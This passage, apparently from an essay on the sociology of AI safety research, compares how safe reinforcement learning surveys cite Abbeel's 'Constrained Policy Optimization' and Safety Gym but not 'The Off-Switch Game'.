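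Pieter Abbeel's record supports this. In 2017 he published "Constrained Policy Optimization" at ICML, with Joshua Achiam, David Held and Aviv Tamar, and "The Off-Switch Game" at IJCAI. The ICML paper gave researchers an algorithm for the standard constrained problem, and all three surveys in the sample cite it, as do Brunke and colleagues. None of the three cites "The Off-Switch Game". Abbeel's reputation was the same for both papers, and although ICML is a more natural venue for reinforcement learning, the surveys cite plenty of work from IJCAI and AAAI. All four surveys also cite OpenAI's Safety Gym, which Achiam and Amodei helped to create, so the subfield was willing to use work by people known for their interest in AI safety when that work included a cost function to limit.
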